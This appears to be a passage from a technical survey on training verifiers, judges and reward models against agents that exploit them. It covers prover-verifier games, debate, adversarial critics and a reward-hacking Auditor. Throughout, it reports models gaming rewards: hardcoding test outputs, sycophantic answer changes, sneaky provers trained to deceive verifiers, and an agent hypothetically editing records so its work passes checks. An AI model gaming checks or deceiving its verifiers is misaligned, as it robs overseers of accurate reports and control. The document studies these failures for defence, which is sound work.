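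Changing the order of the judge's work helped far more. When told to recompute the answer, the judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, it accepted only 1.2%, even though the model's answer was visible throughout. A judge that solves the problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here.

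The method needs a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that can be compared exactly. On the coding problems, where correct programs can look very different, it reduced the gap for an 8B judge from 38 to 23 points. For the 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points.

Self-play doesn't always go wrong. When a Gemma model played both roles, the judge's pass rate rose significantly in only three of five runs.

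### Correcting the verifier during the search

Another option is to keep checking the verifier against ground truth. M and Karmakar tested this in a small synthetic setting with 40 tasks. Each task has a hidden program made of four simple arithmetic operations, and a candidate program's true reward is the share of eight test inputs on which it gives the right output. At each of 250 steps, an attacker tries 16 small changes to a program and moves to the version the verifier scores highest.

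The attacker reached a true reward of 0.869 against a sound verifier, which runs the program, so the attacker could raise its score only by improving the program. The frozen verifier was a simple formula, fitted once to 1,000 examples, that predicted the reward from the program's operations. Within about 15 steps, the attacker got stuck on programs whose reward the formula overestimated, and the true reward stayed at 0.178. In the third condition, the researchers ran 25 of the attacker's programs every 25 steps and refitted the formula to the results. This raised the true reward to 0.297, only about a sixth of the way from the frozen verifier's result to the sound verifier's.

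A larger replication with 100 tasks gave mixed results. Under the same type of attack, the corrected verifier did no better than the frozen one (0.207 against 0.211). M and Karmakar attribute this to a fault in the attacker, which compared new programs with an out-of-date score and stopped moving to new ones. With the fault fixed, the corrected verifier reached 0.282, but they made this change after seeing the result. A test with an attacker designed to move to programs the corrections hadn't covered gives better evidence. The corrected verifier still beat the frozen one, by 0.279 to 0.206, and it overrated the attacker's programs by only 0.04, compared with 0.26.

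The paper also reports a test with GRPO in which training against a frozen reward model reduced the true reward by 90%. Training against a reward model refitted using real outcomes for 10% of the work ended with a true reward six times as high as with the frozen model.

### Does every fixed reward eventually fail?

*The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed reward function can remain effective as an agent becomes more capable, because training rewards the agent for exploiting any gap between what the verifier checks and what the user wants, and a stronger agent finds more of these gaps. It concludes that developers have to keep improving the verifier along with the agent.

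The paper adds that this is consistent with Rice's theorem, under which no algorithm can correctly decide a nontrivial property of program behavior for every program. The theorem doesn't establish the claim, because a verifier only needs to be right about the programs that an agent submits, and many of those are easy to check.

The paper's main experiment trains a coding agent with a monitor that penalizes shortcuts, such as looking up the original fix. After each stretch of training, a reviewer model searches recent runs for new shortcuts and adds them to the monitor's list. Without the monitor, 28.57% of runs across three benchmarks passed the tests using a listed shortcut, and 40.2% passed without using one. With the monitor, the shares were 0.56% and 60.5%.

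The monitor used in training also produced these figures, so any shortcut it missed was counted as honest work. The experiment also compares an updated monitor with no monitor, without a third run in which the list stayed fixed, so it can't show that the updates made the difference. The fullest version of the paper's proposal, training the evaluator and the agent together, is still future work.

A study that Gupta and Joshi cite provides stronger support. In it, a judge without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. The Terminal-Bench attacks also support this, since Claude Opus 5 got past many more of the unmodified graders than Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

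Other results count against the general claim. In the replication by M and Karmakar, a stronger fixed verifier kept choosing better programs as the number of candidates rose to 4,096, although it captured a shrinking share of what a sound verifier would have found. In the rubric experiments, the strong judge's rate of wrongly credited criteria didn't grow during training. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained models with 14 and 32 billion parameters against the weak judge, and these exploited it about as much as the 7-billion-parameter model did. But all of these tests were short compared with frontier model training, so they can't rule out a later failure.

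The evidence better supports the narrower claim that a fixed reward fails when it contains an error that the agent can trigger and is likely to come across. Stronger agents will probably come across more of these errors. A reward that measures the goal exactly, like the sound verifier in the synthetic tasks, has none, but few real tasks have such a reward.

Even an exact reward gives GRPO nothing to learn from when every response in a group passes, because all the responses get the same reward. *The Verification Horizon* also counts this saturation as a failure of the reward, which makes its claim much easier to accept. But the remedy for saturation may be harder tasks with the same verifier.

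## Training a verifier in a game against a deceptive prover

In a prover-verifier game, developers train a verifier against a generator, called the *prover*, that earns reward by deceiving it. The prover sends the verifier a solution or an argument, and the verifier decides whether to accept it. The verifier is usually the weaker model, because the aim is to have a model that people trust check a stronger one that they don't. Most of the judges in the experiments above stayed fixed while a model learned to exploit their errors. In this game, the verifier trains on the deceptions that fool it.

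### Completeness and soundness

The game comes from interactive proofs, a part of theoretical computer science in which the prover has unlimited computing power and may lie. Such a system is *complete* if some prover can always convince the verifier when the right answer is yes, which means the false rejection rate is zero with that prover. It is *sound* if no prover can get the verifier to say yes when the right answer is no, which means the false acceptance rate is always zero. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, because a verifier that always says yes is complete and one that always says no is sound.

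*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a game between two neural networks. The verifier's loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gives to the right answer. The prover's loss is −ln q, where q is the probability the verifier gives to "yes", whether or not "yes" is right. The two networks therefore cooperate when the right answer is "yes" and compete when it is "no".

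Whether this produces a good verifier depends on which player commits to a strategy first. Suppose the prover commits first, and the right answer is yes for half of the problems. If the prover's messages carry no information, the verifier can do no better than give yes a 50% probability every time, so the prover's average loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If the messages let the verifier give yes a 99% probability when it is correct and 1% when it isn't, the prover's loss is 0.01 in the first case and 4.61 in the second, an average of 2.31. The prover therefore does better by sending noise, a failure that Anil and colleagues call "flood-the-zone".

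A verifier that commits first must choose its rule knowing that the prover will then look for the best way to exploit it. Its best choice is a rule that an honest prover can satisfy (completeness) and a dishonest one can't (soundness). Game theorists call the result a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which the leader picks the strategy that works best once the follower has responded to it. Anil and colleagues prove that the equilibria led by the verifier are exactly the complete and sound systems, provided that such a rule is available to the verifier.

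The verifier must also choose its rule before it sees the problem. Otherwise it can commit to the right answer for that problem without learning to check anything. If the prover and verifier choose at the same time, there is still an equilibrium in which the verifier uses a good rule, but there is also one in which it ignores the prover's messages, because the prover then has no reason to send useful ones.

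Anil and colleagues tested the game on toy tasks. In one, a 10×10 image contains a small plus sign, and the verifier has to decide whether the plus has a particular color while looking at only part of the image. The prover tells it where to look. High accuracy during training would prove little, since the verifier might have learned to recognize some habit of this particular prover that gives away the answer. The researchers therefore froze the verifier and attacked it, either by training the prover further or by optimizing the messages directly. The verifier rejected every false claim under the first attack and 99% under the second. Another verifier, trained with a prover that always cooperated, rejected none. (The paper labels these figures as precision, but a verifier that accepts every true claim can't have a precision of zero. They must be the share of false claims rejected, or specificity,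 a term that the captions of the paper's tables also use.)

### One round of training

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the game to language models at OpenAI. The verifier had to predict whether a written solution to a grade-school math problem reached the right answer. One language model played the prover in two roles, depending on its prompt. It earned reward for convincing solutions, which had to be correct in the *helpful* role and wrong in the *sneaky* role.

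Their theory puts two conditions on the prover's reward. A solution that fits the prover's role must always earn more than one that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, a more convincing one must earn more. If the prover can be any function from problems to solutions, the verifier-led equilibria are again exactly the complete and sound systems.

The reward that worked best in practice breaks the first condition. For each problem and role, the prover writes a batch of solutions, and the verifier gives each a score V. Subtracting the batch average gives V′, and the reward is then:

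- V′, if V′ is positive and the solution fits the role
- −V′, if V′ is positive and the solution doesn't fit the role
- −1, if V′ is zero or negative

The table is a worked example of one batch, with invented scores that average 0.5. In real training each role has its own batch, but here both roles use the same four solutions so that their rewards are easier to compare.

| Solution | V | V′ | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
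|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| B, wrong | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| C, correct | 0.0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| D, wrong | −1.0 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the prover learns to write more solutions like A. But it loses less for B, which is wrong but fairly convincing, than for C, which is correct but unconvincing. Kirchner and colleagues accepted this because they wanted the prover to prioritize being convincing over fitting its role.

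Suppose the sneaky prover has improved, and on a new problem it writes a wrong solution that the verifier scores at 2.5, while a correct one scores 2.0. This pair goes into the verifier's training data for the next round. Apart from a small term that keeps scores near zero, the verifier's loss on a pair is −ln σ(d), where d is the correct solution's score minus the wrong one's and σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). Here d is −0.5 and the loss is 0.97. If the retrained verifier gives the correct solution 2.0 and the wrong one −1.0, the loss falls to 0.05 and the deception no longer works, so the prover has to find another.

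Both models start each round from their original weights, so only the verifier's training data changes. The data mixes solutions from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, which should keep the verifier from forgetting the tricks of earlier provers. It contains equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions. The prover and verifier also train on separate halves of the problems.

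The results depend on the choice of reward. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that follows the theory more closely. A solution earns its score if it fits the role and a fixed penalty of −2 if it doesn't. Under this reward, later verifiers weren't consistently harder to fool. A very small model could tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones throughout training, which suggests that the two roles had developed different styles. The verifier could then predict correctness from style without checking the math, much like the toy verifier that recognizes its prover's habits. With the reward in the table, the two roles were easy to tell apart in early rounds but almost impossible to tell apart by the last.

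### What the 2024 experiment found

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main runs the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. To measure robustness, the researchers trained new sneaky provers against each frozen verifier and counted the training steps until a prover deceived it. This number generally rose over five rounds. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute. Verifiers with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the three types of attack until round 4.

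These results fall well short of establishing soundness, which requires that no deception can fool the verifier. They show only that three types of attack, using a limited budget and the same family of models, didn't find one that could. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are far from complete.

The verifier also has to be the right size. When it had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetitive nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. Poorly chosen training settings could also explain both failures.

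OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) tested whether solutions that a small model can check are also easier for people to check, a property the researchers call *legibility*. They asked 75 people to judge solutions within 45 seconds each, without a calculator or scratch paper, and collected 15,983 judgments. For comparison, they included solutions from a prover trained only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. People made nearly twice as many errors on these highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones.

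Over the rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged them about as well as the original model's, even though the helpful prover solved many more problems.

Kirchner and colleagues also report in the abstract that people became less accurate on the sneaky prover's solutions, but the evidence for this is much weaker. It comes from an earlier pilot with 10 people and a one-minute limit, which they describe as potentially flawed. Participants worked through solutions from the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could have produced the decline, although practice would have hidden part of it. GPT-4's ratings of short portions of the sneaky solutions provide some support. The worst portion stayed about as bad in every round while the average improved, so the flaws were becoming more localized.

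If the decline is real, the game also trains a model that is better at deceiving people. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using that model's subtly flawed solutions to train critics. Hammond and Adam-Day warn in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) that training powerful models to persuade a verifier could also lead to the manipulation of humans.

### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was less accurate than the prover trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the *legibility tax*. OpenAI reports that training with the game achieved half the improvement of training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the prover trained only for correctness. Together, these figures imply that the original model scored about 40%.

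One likely cause is that the model has to use the same text to solve the problem and to explain the solution. A model often solves a problem more reliably if it can try several approaches and go back over its work, but a reader with 45 seconds needs a short, direct argument. Another possible cause is that the helpful and sneaky provers share their weights. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, just as the sneaky prover was learning to produce convincing mistakes. The measured tax may also be too high, because stopping the correctness-only training earlier would have given a less accurate but more legible model to compare with.

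Kim and Lee first train a *solver* only to get the right answer, then freeze it and train a *translator* to rewrite its solutions in a form that the verifier can check. The translator has two roles. In its faithful role, it must keep the solver's answer, even if that answer is wrong. In its sneaky role, it also sees the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one.

Their theorem concerns the game in which the verifier commits first. The game is at equilibrium exactly when the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer, and the verifier accepts that translator's output when the answer is right and rejects every solution with a wrong answer. Unlike the 2024 theorem, it doesn't require the solver to always be right. When the solver is wrong, a faithful translation should fail the check, so the user learns not to trust the answer.

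In the experiment, the solver and translator started from Llama-2-7b-chat and the verifier from Qwen2-1.5B. Kim and Lee tested them on 1,024 grade-school math problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original Llama model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the tax almost disappeared. But a translator that copied the solver's text unchanged would also have kept the accuracy, so this result doesn't show that the translations are easier to check. Kim and Lee didn't test that with people. They observed that the translations became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first.

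The comparison with the ordinary game is also doubtful. The prover in that game kept only about 27% of the improvement from correctness training, compared with half in OpenAI's experiment. Kim and Lee point out that it had to write its proof without reasoning first, which may account for much of the gap. A fairer baseline would let it reason privately and show the verifier only the finished proof.

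A translation doesn't have to describe how the solver reached its answer. This hardly matters for a math problem, since a valid proof establishes the answer however the model found it. It matters more when the user wants to know how the model behaved, for example whether a coding agent worked out a fix or looked it up.

### Letting the verifier ask questions

In the games so far, the prover sends one message and the verifier reacts to it. Hammond and Adam-Day study versions in which the verifier can ask questions over several rounds. In theory, a verifier that receives a single message can check problems in NP, those whose answers have short proofs. If it can ask questions over many rounds, it can check anything in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with limited memory but unlimited time. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

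Hammond and Adam-Day also show that the 2021 theorem depends on restrictive assumptions, such as a prover that always sends the same message for the same problem. Without these assumptions, the single-message game may have equilibria that are not valid proof systems, and some valid proof systems may not be equilibria. They prove a similar theorem for the version with questions, but it requires the verifier to minimize its error on the worst input, whereas ordinary training minimizes the average error.

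One of their experiments shows why questions help. The verifier has to decide whether two small networks of points and links have the same structure. It can pick a point in one network and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. If the structures differ, a dishonest prover will struggle to supply one. When verifiers could question a single prover, they learned to classify the pairs almost perfectly. In the single-message game, where they couldn't ask anything, they did no better than before.

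The results were less striking on a more realistic task, in which GPT-4o-mini decided whether Python programs met their specifications, with GPT-4o as the prover. Half of the programs contained a subtle bug, typically made by changing about seven characters. Every version of the game improved on a verifier trained alone, and the versions with questions improved on it most, by around 11%. But the lone verifier had learned to reject too many programs, because its training kept only the examples it had judged correctly. When the researchers corrected for this, its average accuracy rose considerably, so part of the game's original advantage probably came from a weak baseline.

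Neither trained verifier has a guarantee that holds for each claim. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, get one by allowing only checks with a known chance of catching a false claim. For example, if a model claims that C is the product of two large matrices A and B, a person can pick a random list x of zeros and ones and test whether A(Bx) equals Cx, which takes far less work than multiplying the matrices. A wrong product passes this test with probability at most one half, so it passes five independent tests with probability at most 1/32, or about 3%, however persuasive the model is.

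Extra checks also give a true claim more chances to fail. If the person carries out each check correctly 98% of the time (an invented figure), a true claim passes all five only about 90% of the time. Zhang and colleagues' theory gives the number of checks that keeps both errors acceptably low, but somebody has to supply the error bounds. These bounds are easy to supply for matrix products but hard for a claim such as "this patch fixes the bug". The paper's experiments used a language model in place of the person, so they don't measure how often people make mistakes.

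### Debate and obfuscated arguments

Debate adds a second strong model, which argues against the first in front of a weaker judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large code change. The first model writes the code, and the second claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the function step by step. The second then disputes one step, a call to a library, and the argument narrows until the judge only has to find out which version of the library is installed and doesn't need to understand the whole change.

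Experiments moderately support debate. Zhang and colleagues cite several in which judges were more accurate when two models debated than when a single model argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. Hammond and Adam-Day cite one in which debate helped the judge more than a single advocate did, but relatively little compared with working alone.

The method also has a serious weakness, the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into many subclaims that are very hard to check. Both debaters may know that the argument contains a flaw somewhere, but the honest one can't find it to show the judge. This happened in experiments with human debaters. A later design, doubly-efficient debate, avoids the problem by making the debater write out the complete argument in advance, which gives up the main advantage of narrowing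 down.

Prover-estimator debate instead lets the opponent express doubt without locating the flaw. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe the steps:

1. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator, Bob, gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or right.
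4. That subclaim becomes the new claim, and the process repeats until the judge can decide a claim directly.

In each round, the judge checks whether Bob's probabilities for the subclaims are consistent with his probability for the claim above them. Alice gains if Bob is wrong in the direction she named and loses if he isn't, and Bob's payoff is the opposite. The stakes more than double each round (for example, 3, 9 and 27), so the last round outweighs all the earlier ones together, and Bob can't profit by lying early and becoming honest later.

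In a made-up example, Alice's argument has 100 steps that must all be true, and she knows that one is false but not which one. Bob gives every step a probability of 99%. Alice can't name a step where she expects that probability to be too high or too low, so the obfuscation earns her an expected reward of about zero.

Suppose instead that all 100 steps are true. Bob can still give each one a probability of 99%, which is only one point too low. But if he treats the steps as independent, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so these small errors let him cast doubt on a true conclusion. To prevent this, the protocol requires *stability*: small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims must not have a large effect on the probability of the main claim. An argument from independent pieces of evidence can be stable. For example, if a conclusion holds whenever at least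 two of three independent pieces are sound, and each is sound with probability 90%, the conclusion has a probability of 97%.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a stable argument made of solvable subclaims can win against any dishonest estimator. They also prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using comparable computation, even if the argument is obfuscated or unstable. The protocol therefore gives up some true conclusions to keep out false ones. The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how the preprint defined stability. The July 2026 revision defines stability by the probability of each subclaim on its own, not its probability given other subclaims.

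In replies to the 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research, Barnes praised the formal work but didn't think it should change anyone's view of obfuscation very much. A protocol can always stay safe by ignoring arguments that might be obfuscated. She had always seen the difficulty as accepting the honest arguments that resemble them, and the new protocol doesn't solve her original examples. She also said the stability condition seemed to exclude any proof in which every step has to be correct. Irving agreed and added that most later experiments had been too weak to detect obfuscation at all. Jacob Pfau was more positive and suggested that the result should significantly change the views of most people who knew about the problem.

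Barnes's objection seems right for agent work, where a program or plan often fails if any one part is wrong. The objection would be weaker if developers could show that most such work also has a stable argument in its favor, for instance one based on many independent tests. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave this question open and note that a judge may not be able to tell whether pieces of evidence are independent.

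Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the method assumes the two have similar abilities and that Bob can see what Alice knows. If Alice is a much stronger model, she may find arguments that Bob can't defend against. Prover-estimator debate therefore needs an estimator about as capable as the prover, whereas Kirchner and colleagues got their best results with a verifier hundreds or thousands of times smaller.

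### From written solutions to agents

Training requires a way to tell which answers are right. The math problems have known numerical answers, which a short program can compare with the prover's. Both the prover's reward and the verifier's training depend on that comparison. Much open-ended agent work has no such answers. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a verifier trained on problems with known answers will also work on problems without them, but they didn't test this.

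Tests could supply the labels for coding tasks, but their errors would then distort the training of both the provers and the verifier. If a test wrongly fails a correct patch, the sneaky prover earns reward for making that patch look convincing, and the verifier learns to reject it. If a test passes a bad patch, the helpful prover earns reward for it, and the verifier learns to accept it.

The verifier in these experiments also judges only text. This is reasonable for a math solution, because any mistake is in the text. But in the flight-booking example, only the database shows whether the reservation exists, and training on sneaky math solutions doesn't prepare a verifier to check it.

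Giving the verifier the agent's tool calls and their results would help, as long as the agent can't alter that record. But an agent can also change what a verifier would check. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a conference organizer tests a proposed schedule against fixed records of speakers and rooms. If the agent that wrote the schedule could also edit those records, it could remove a conflict by changing a speaker's recorded availability, and the schedule would then pass every check.

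## Critics and reward models trained against an adapting agent

In a prover-verifier game, the verifier learns from a prover that tries to deceive it. Developers have used the same idea to train checkers for other tasks, such as filtering text or identifying a specific fault. These checkers may train against a person, another model or the generator itself.

### A classifier that people attacked by hand

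Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, used a deliberately simple task. A language model reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth, in which no character may be injured. A classifier scores each proposed sentence for how likely it is to describe an injury, and the system discards any that score above a threshold. A false acceptance is a sentence that describes an injury but isn't discarded.

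The researchers attacked the classifier in three rounds. Contractors first wrote injurious passages that the classifier scored as safe. GPT-3 then paraphrased those passages to produce more of them. In the last round, contractors had a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on all the examples collected so far.

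This roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. Performance on ordinary stories hardly changed. Each version of the classifier missed two or three of 2,447 injurious sentences and rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones. These false rejections did little damage because the generator could produce another sentence.

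The training slowed attackers down but didn't stop them. They could still fool a classifier with a false acceptance rate of about 0.1% on ordinary text in less than half an hour. The failures that contractors found became milder, but the researchers could still find failures involving direct injuries with the same tool. They also tried and failed to train a language model as the attacker, so each new round of attacks depended largely on paid human work.

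### A critic that earns reward for real faults

*RLAC* (Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic; Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human attackers with a critic that trains alongside the generator. The method is for outputs that must satisfy many criteria, such as a biography in which every fact must be true or a program that must handle every possible input. Checking every fact takes a lot of work, and checking every input is impossible.

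Let R(a, c) be 1 if output a satisfies criterion c and 0 if it doesn't. An output is fully correct only if its lowest R is 1, so the generator should maximize the average of min R(a, c), where the minimum is over all criteria. RLAC has the critic search for that minimum. The critic reads the output and names one criterion that it probably fails, and an outside validator checks only that one. The objective becomes:

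max (over generators) min (over critics) E[R(a, c)]

The two objectives agree only if the critic finds a failed criterion whenever there is one. A real critic misses some failures, so a faulty output can still earn full reward.

For code, the critic proposes a test input. The validator runs a reference solution on it to get the expected output, then runs the generator's program and compares the two outputs. Suppose the task is to print a year as two digits, and the generator's program drops the first two digits. This is right for 1976 but turns 476 into 6. The table gives the rewards for this program and for a correct one.

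| Generator's program | Critic's input | Validator's result | Critic | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops two digits | 476 | Prints 6, reference prints 76 | 1 | 0 |
| Drops two digits | 1976 | Both print 76 | 0 | 1 |
| Correct | 476 | Both print 76 | 0 | 1 |
| Correct | The word "year" | Invalid test, because the reference fails too | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, the generator earns full reward for a wrong program because the critic chose a poor test. The critic earns nothing, so training pushes it towards inputs like 476.

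Both models learn by direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse responses. The generator's pairs each contain an output a⁺ that passed its check and an output a⁻ that failed. Its loss is −ln σ(d), the same form as the verifier's loss in the 2024 prover-verifier game, but with

d = β[ln(π(a⁺)/π₀(a⁺)) − ln(π(a⁻)/π₀(a⁻))]

Here π is the probability that the current model gives an output, π₀ is the probability that a reference copy of the model gives it, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the passing output becomes more likely relative to the failing one. Each of the critic's pairs contains one criterion that exposed a real fault and one that didn't.

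Wu and colleagues tested RLAC on biographies, using Wikipedia as the validator's source. The table shows average results for eight-sentence biographies that Qwen3-8B wrote about 50 people.

| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| Fixed reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | – |
| Checking every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
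| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

RLAC's reduction in checks is more convincing than its gain in accuracy. In three runs with the smaller Qwen3-4B, RLAC averaged 83.1% accuracy, compared with 79.3% for checking every fact, with standard deviations of about 1.6 points. RLAC needed less than a fifth as many checks.

RLAC improved code generation only slightly, raising the average score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct across several coding benchmarks from 55.1 to 56.6, while reinforcement learning with the dataset's existing tests raised it to 55.9. But RLAC trained on only 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000. Its reference solutions came from a language model. Wu and colleagues kept only those that passed the dataset's tests, but an undetected bug in a reference could still lead RLAC to penalize a correct program.

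### Inputs that separate two programs

A verifier can look for revealing inputs even when nobody has a reference solution. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, trained one that reads a programming problem and two candidate programs, runs code over several turns, and then writes a small program that generates a test input. Its reward is:

- −1, if the input breaks the problem's rules or the verifier produces none
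- 0, if both candidates give the same output
- +1, if their outputs differ

In the year example, an input of 476 would score +1 because it distinguishes the faulty program from the correct one, and 1976 would score 0.

The researchers first fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 60,000 successful attempts by a much larger model. They then trained it with GRPO for 400 steps, favoring pairs of programs that only a few inputs could distinguish. The programs came from a fixed dataset, so the verifier learned to expose mistakes in them but was never trained against a generator that adapted to it.

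Finding an input on which two programs produce different outputs doesn't show which program is correct. Ma and colleagues use voting to choose among as many as 64 candidates. They run every candidate on 512 inputs, and for each input, every program in the largest group with matching outputs gets one vote. If five of eight programs print 76 and three print 6, the five each get a vote. This works well if correct programs produce the same outputs and faulty ones fail in different ways, but if most candidates share a mistake, the vote will favor programs with that mistake.

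On OJBench, a set of hard contest problems, a randomly chosen program by Qwen3-235B was correct 37.1% of the time. Voting raised this to 44.2% with inputs from ordinary random generators and 48.6% with inputs from the trained verifier. Across five benchmarks and two models writing the programs, the verifier beat the best alternative by 0.8 to 4.4 percentage points when choosing among 64 candidates. Training probably explains most of this advantage. In a comparison with 64 inputs per problem, the trained verifier reached 47.3% on OJBench, while an untrained model more than seven times its size reached 43.2%.

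The verifier can also expose mistakes in a benchmark's tests. In one problem, the goal is to get the largest total by repeatedly removing neighboring pairs from a list and adding up their differences. For the list 98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96, two programs that had passed the benchmark's tests returned 159 and 167. The second program didn't properly enforce the rule that each pair must be neighbors when removed.

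### Detecting exploitation inside a reward model

Developers train reward models on human preferences to score responses for reinforcement learning. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) adds a small network called the Auditor, which estimates whether a response got its score by exploiting flaws in the reward model. The Auditor's input is the reward model's internal activations, the numbers computed just before the final score.

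In the first stage, the Auditor trains against a language model called the Hacker. The Hacker's reward is R + λ ln A, where R is the reward model's score and A is the Auditor's estimated probability that the response is genuine. With λ = 0.5, the second term lowers the reward by 0.05 if A is 0.9 and by 1.15 if A is 0.1. This trains the Hacker to produce responses that score highly and that the Auditor rates as likely to be genuine. A further term keeps its writing close to that of the original model.

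The Auditor needs examples of genuine responses and exploits, and human-preferred responses serve as the genuine ones. A Hacker response counts as an exploit if it scores higher than the preferred response but its activations differ from a rejected response's in a different direction than the preferred response's do. This is only a proxy for exploitation, but an Auditor trained on examples chosen this way detected exploits about as well as one trained on examples chosen with task-specific measurements.

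In the second stage, Beigi and colleagues freeze the Auditor and train a new model with the reward R × A^γ, where R is the reward model's score, A is the Auditor's probability that the response is genuine, and γ is 2 or 3. They compared 500 genuine responses with 500 exploits, all with high scores. The reward model's average score was 0.91 for the genuine responses and 0.89 for the exploits, while the Auditor's average probabilities were 0.89 and 0.21. With γ = 2, a response that the Auditor rates 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one that it rates 0.21 keeps about 4%.

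The researchers tested the method on three forms of reward hacking: *sycophancy*, which here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees; *code gaming*, which means passing visible tests by methods such as hardcoding their outputs; and needlessly long answers. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary reward | Retrained reward model | With the Auditor |
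|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Answer length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Code gaming | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

The model trained with the Auditor was about as helpful as the one trained on the ordinary reward, and its code passed slightly more hidden tests. But it still gamed the tests almost five times as often as the original model.

The retrained reward model had learned from the Hacker's responses, so the comparison suggests that the Auditor adds something beyond better training data. Beigi and colleagues attribute the difference to timing: retraining is a one-time fix that a model can eventually get around, while the Auditor filters rewards throughout training. This explanation is weak because the Auditor is not updated during the second stage either. With longer training, the model might find responses that the Auditor misses.

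The Auditor misclassified only 4% to 9% of high-scoring genuine responses and exploits, but its average AUC was 0.82. Error rates that low would imply a higher AUC, so the two results must come from different sets of responses. The Auditor also had trouble with unfamiliar exploits. Its AUC on code gaming was 0.58 when trained only on sycophancy and 0.55 when trained only on length, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

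### Verifiers trained to help the generator

A verifier can also train with a generator without trying to defeat it. *RL Tango* (2025) trains the generator for a number of training steps, then the verifier, and repeats. The verifier writes judgments on each step of a solution, and each model's progress is meant to help the other.

A model can find a mistake more easily when it has a correct solution for comparison. Wu and Raghunathan (2026) use this fact to train a verifier in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*. They give one copy of a model the reference solution and train another copy, which doesn't have it, to produce the same feedback. The trained copy can then check solutions to new problems without a reference.

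In use, the generator writes a solution, and the verifier either accepts it or explains what is wrong so the generator can revise it. This repeats for up to 20 rounds. Wu and Raghunathan tested this on math problems that Qwen3-8B solved in fewer than 20% of its original attempts. With the trained verifier, Qwen3-8B reached 27.4%, compared with 20.6% when the verifier had no special training. Training the verifier only to give correct verdicts helped much less, probably because the generator also needs to know where the mistake is.

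The researchers then froze the verifier and trained the generator inside this loop, with a reward that depended only on whether the final answer was correct. They started with a generator that ordinary reinforcement learning could no longer improve. On the hard problems, its success rate on the first attempt, before any feedback, rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. On problems that the original model had never solved in 32 attempts, it rose from 10.7% to 14.7%.

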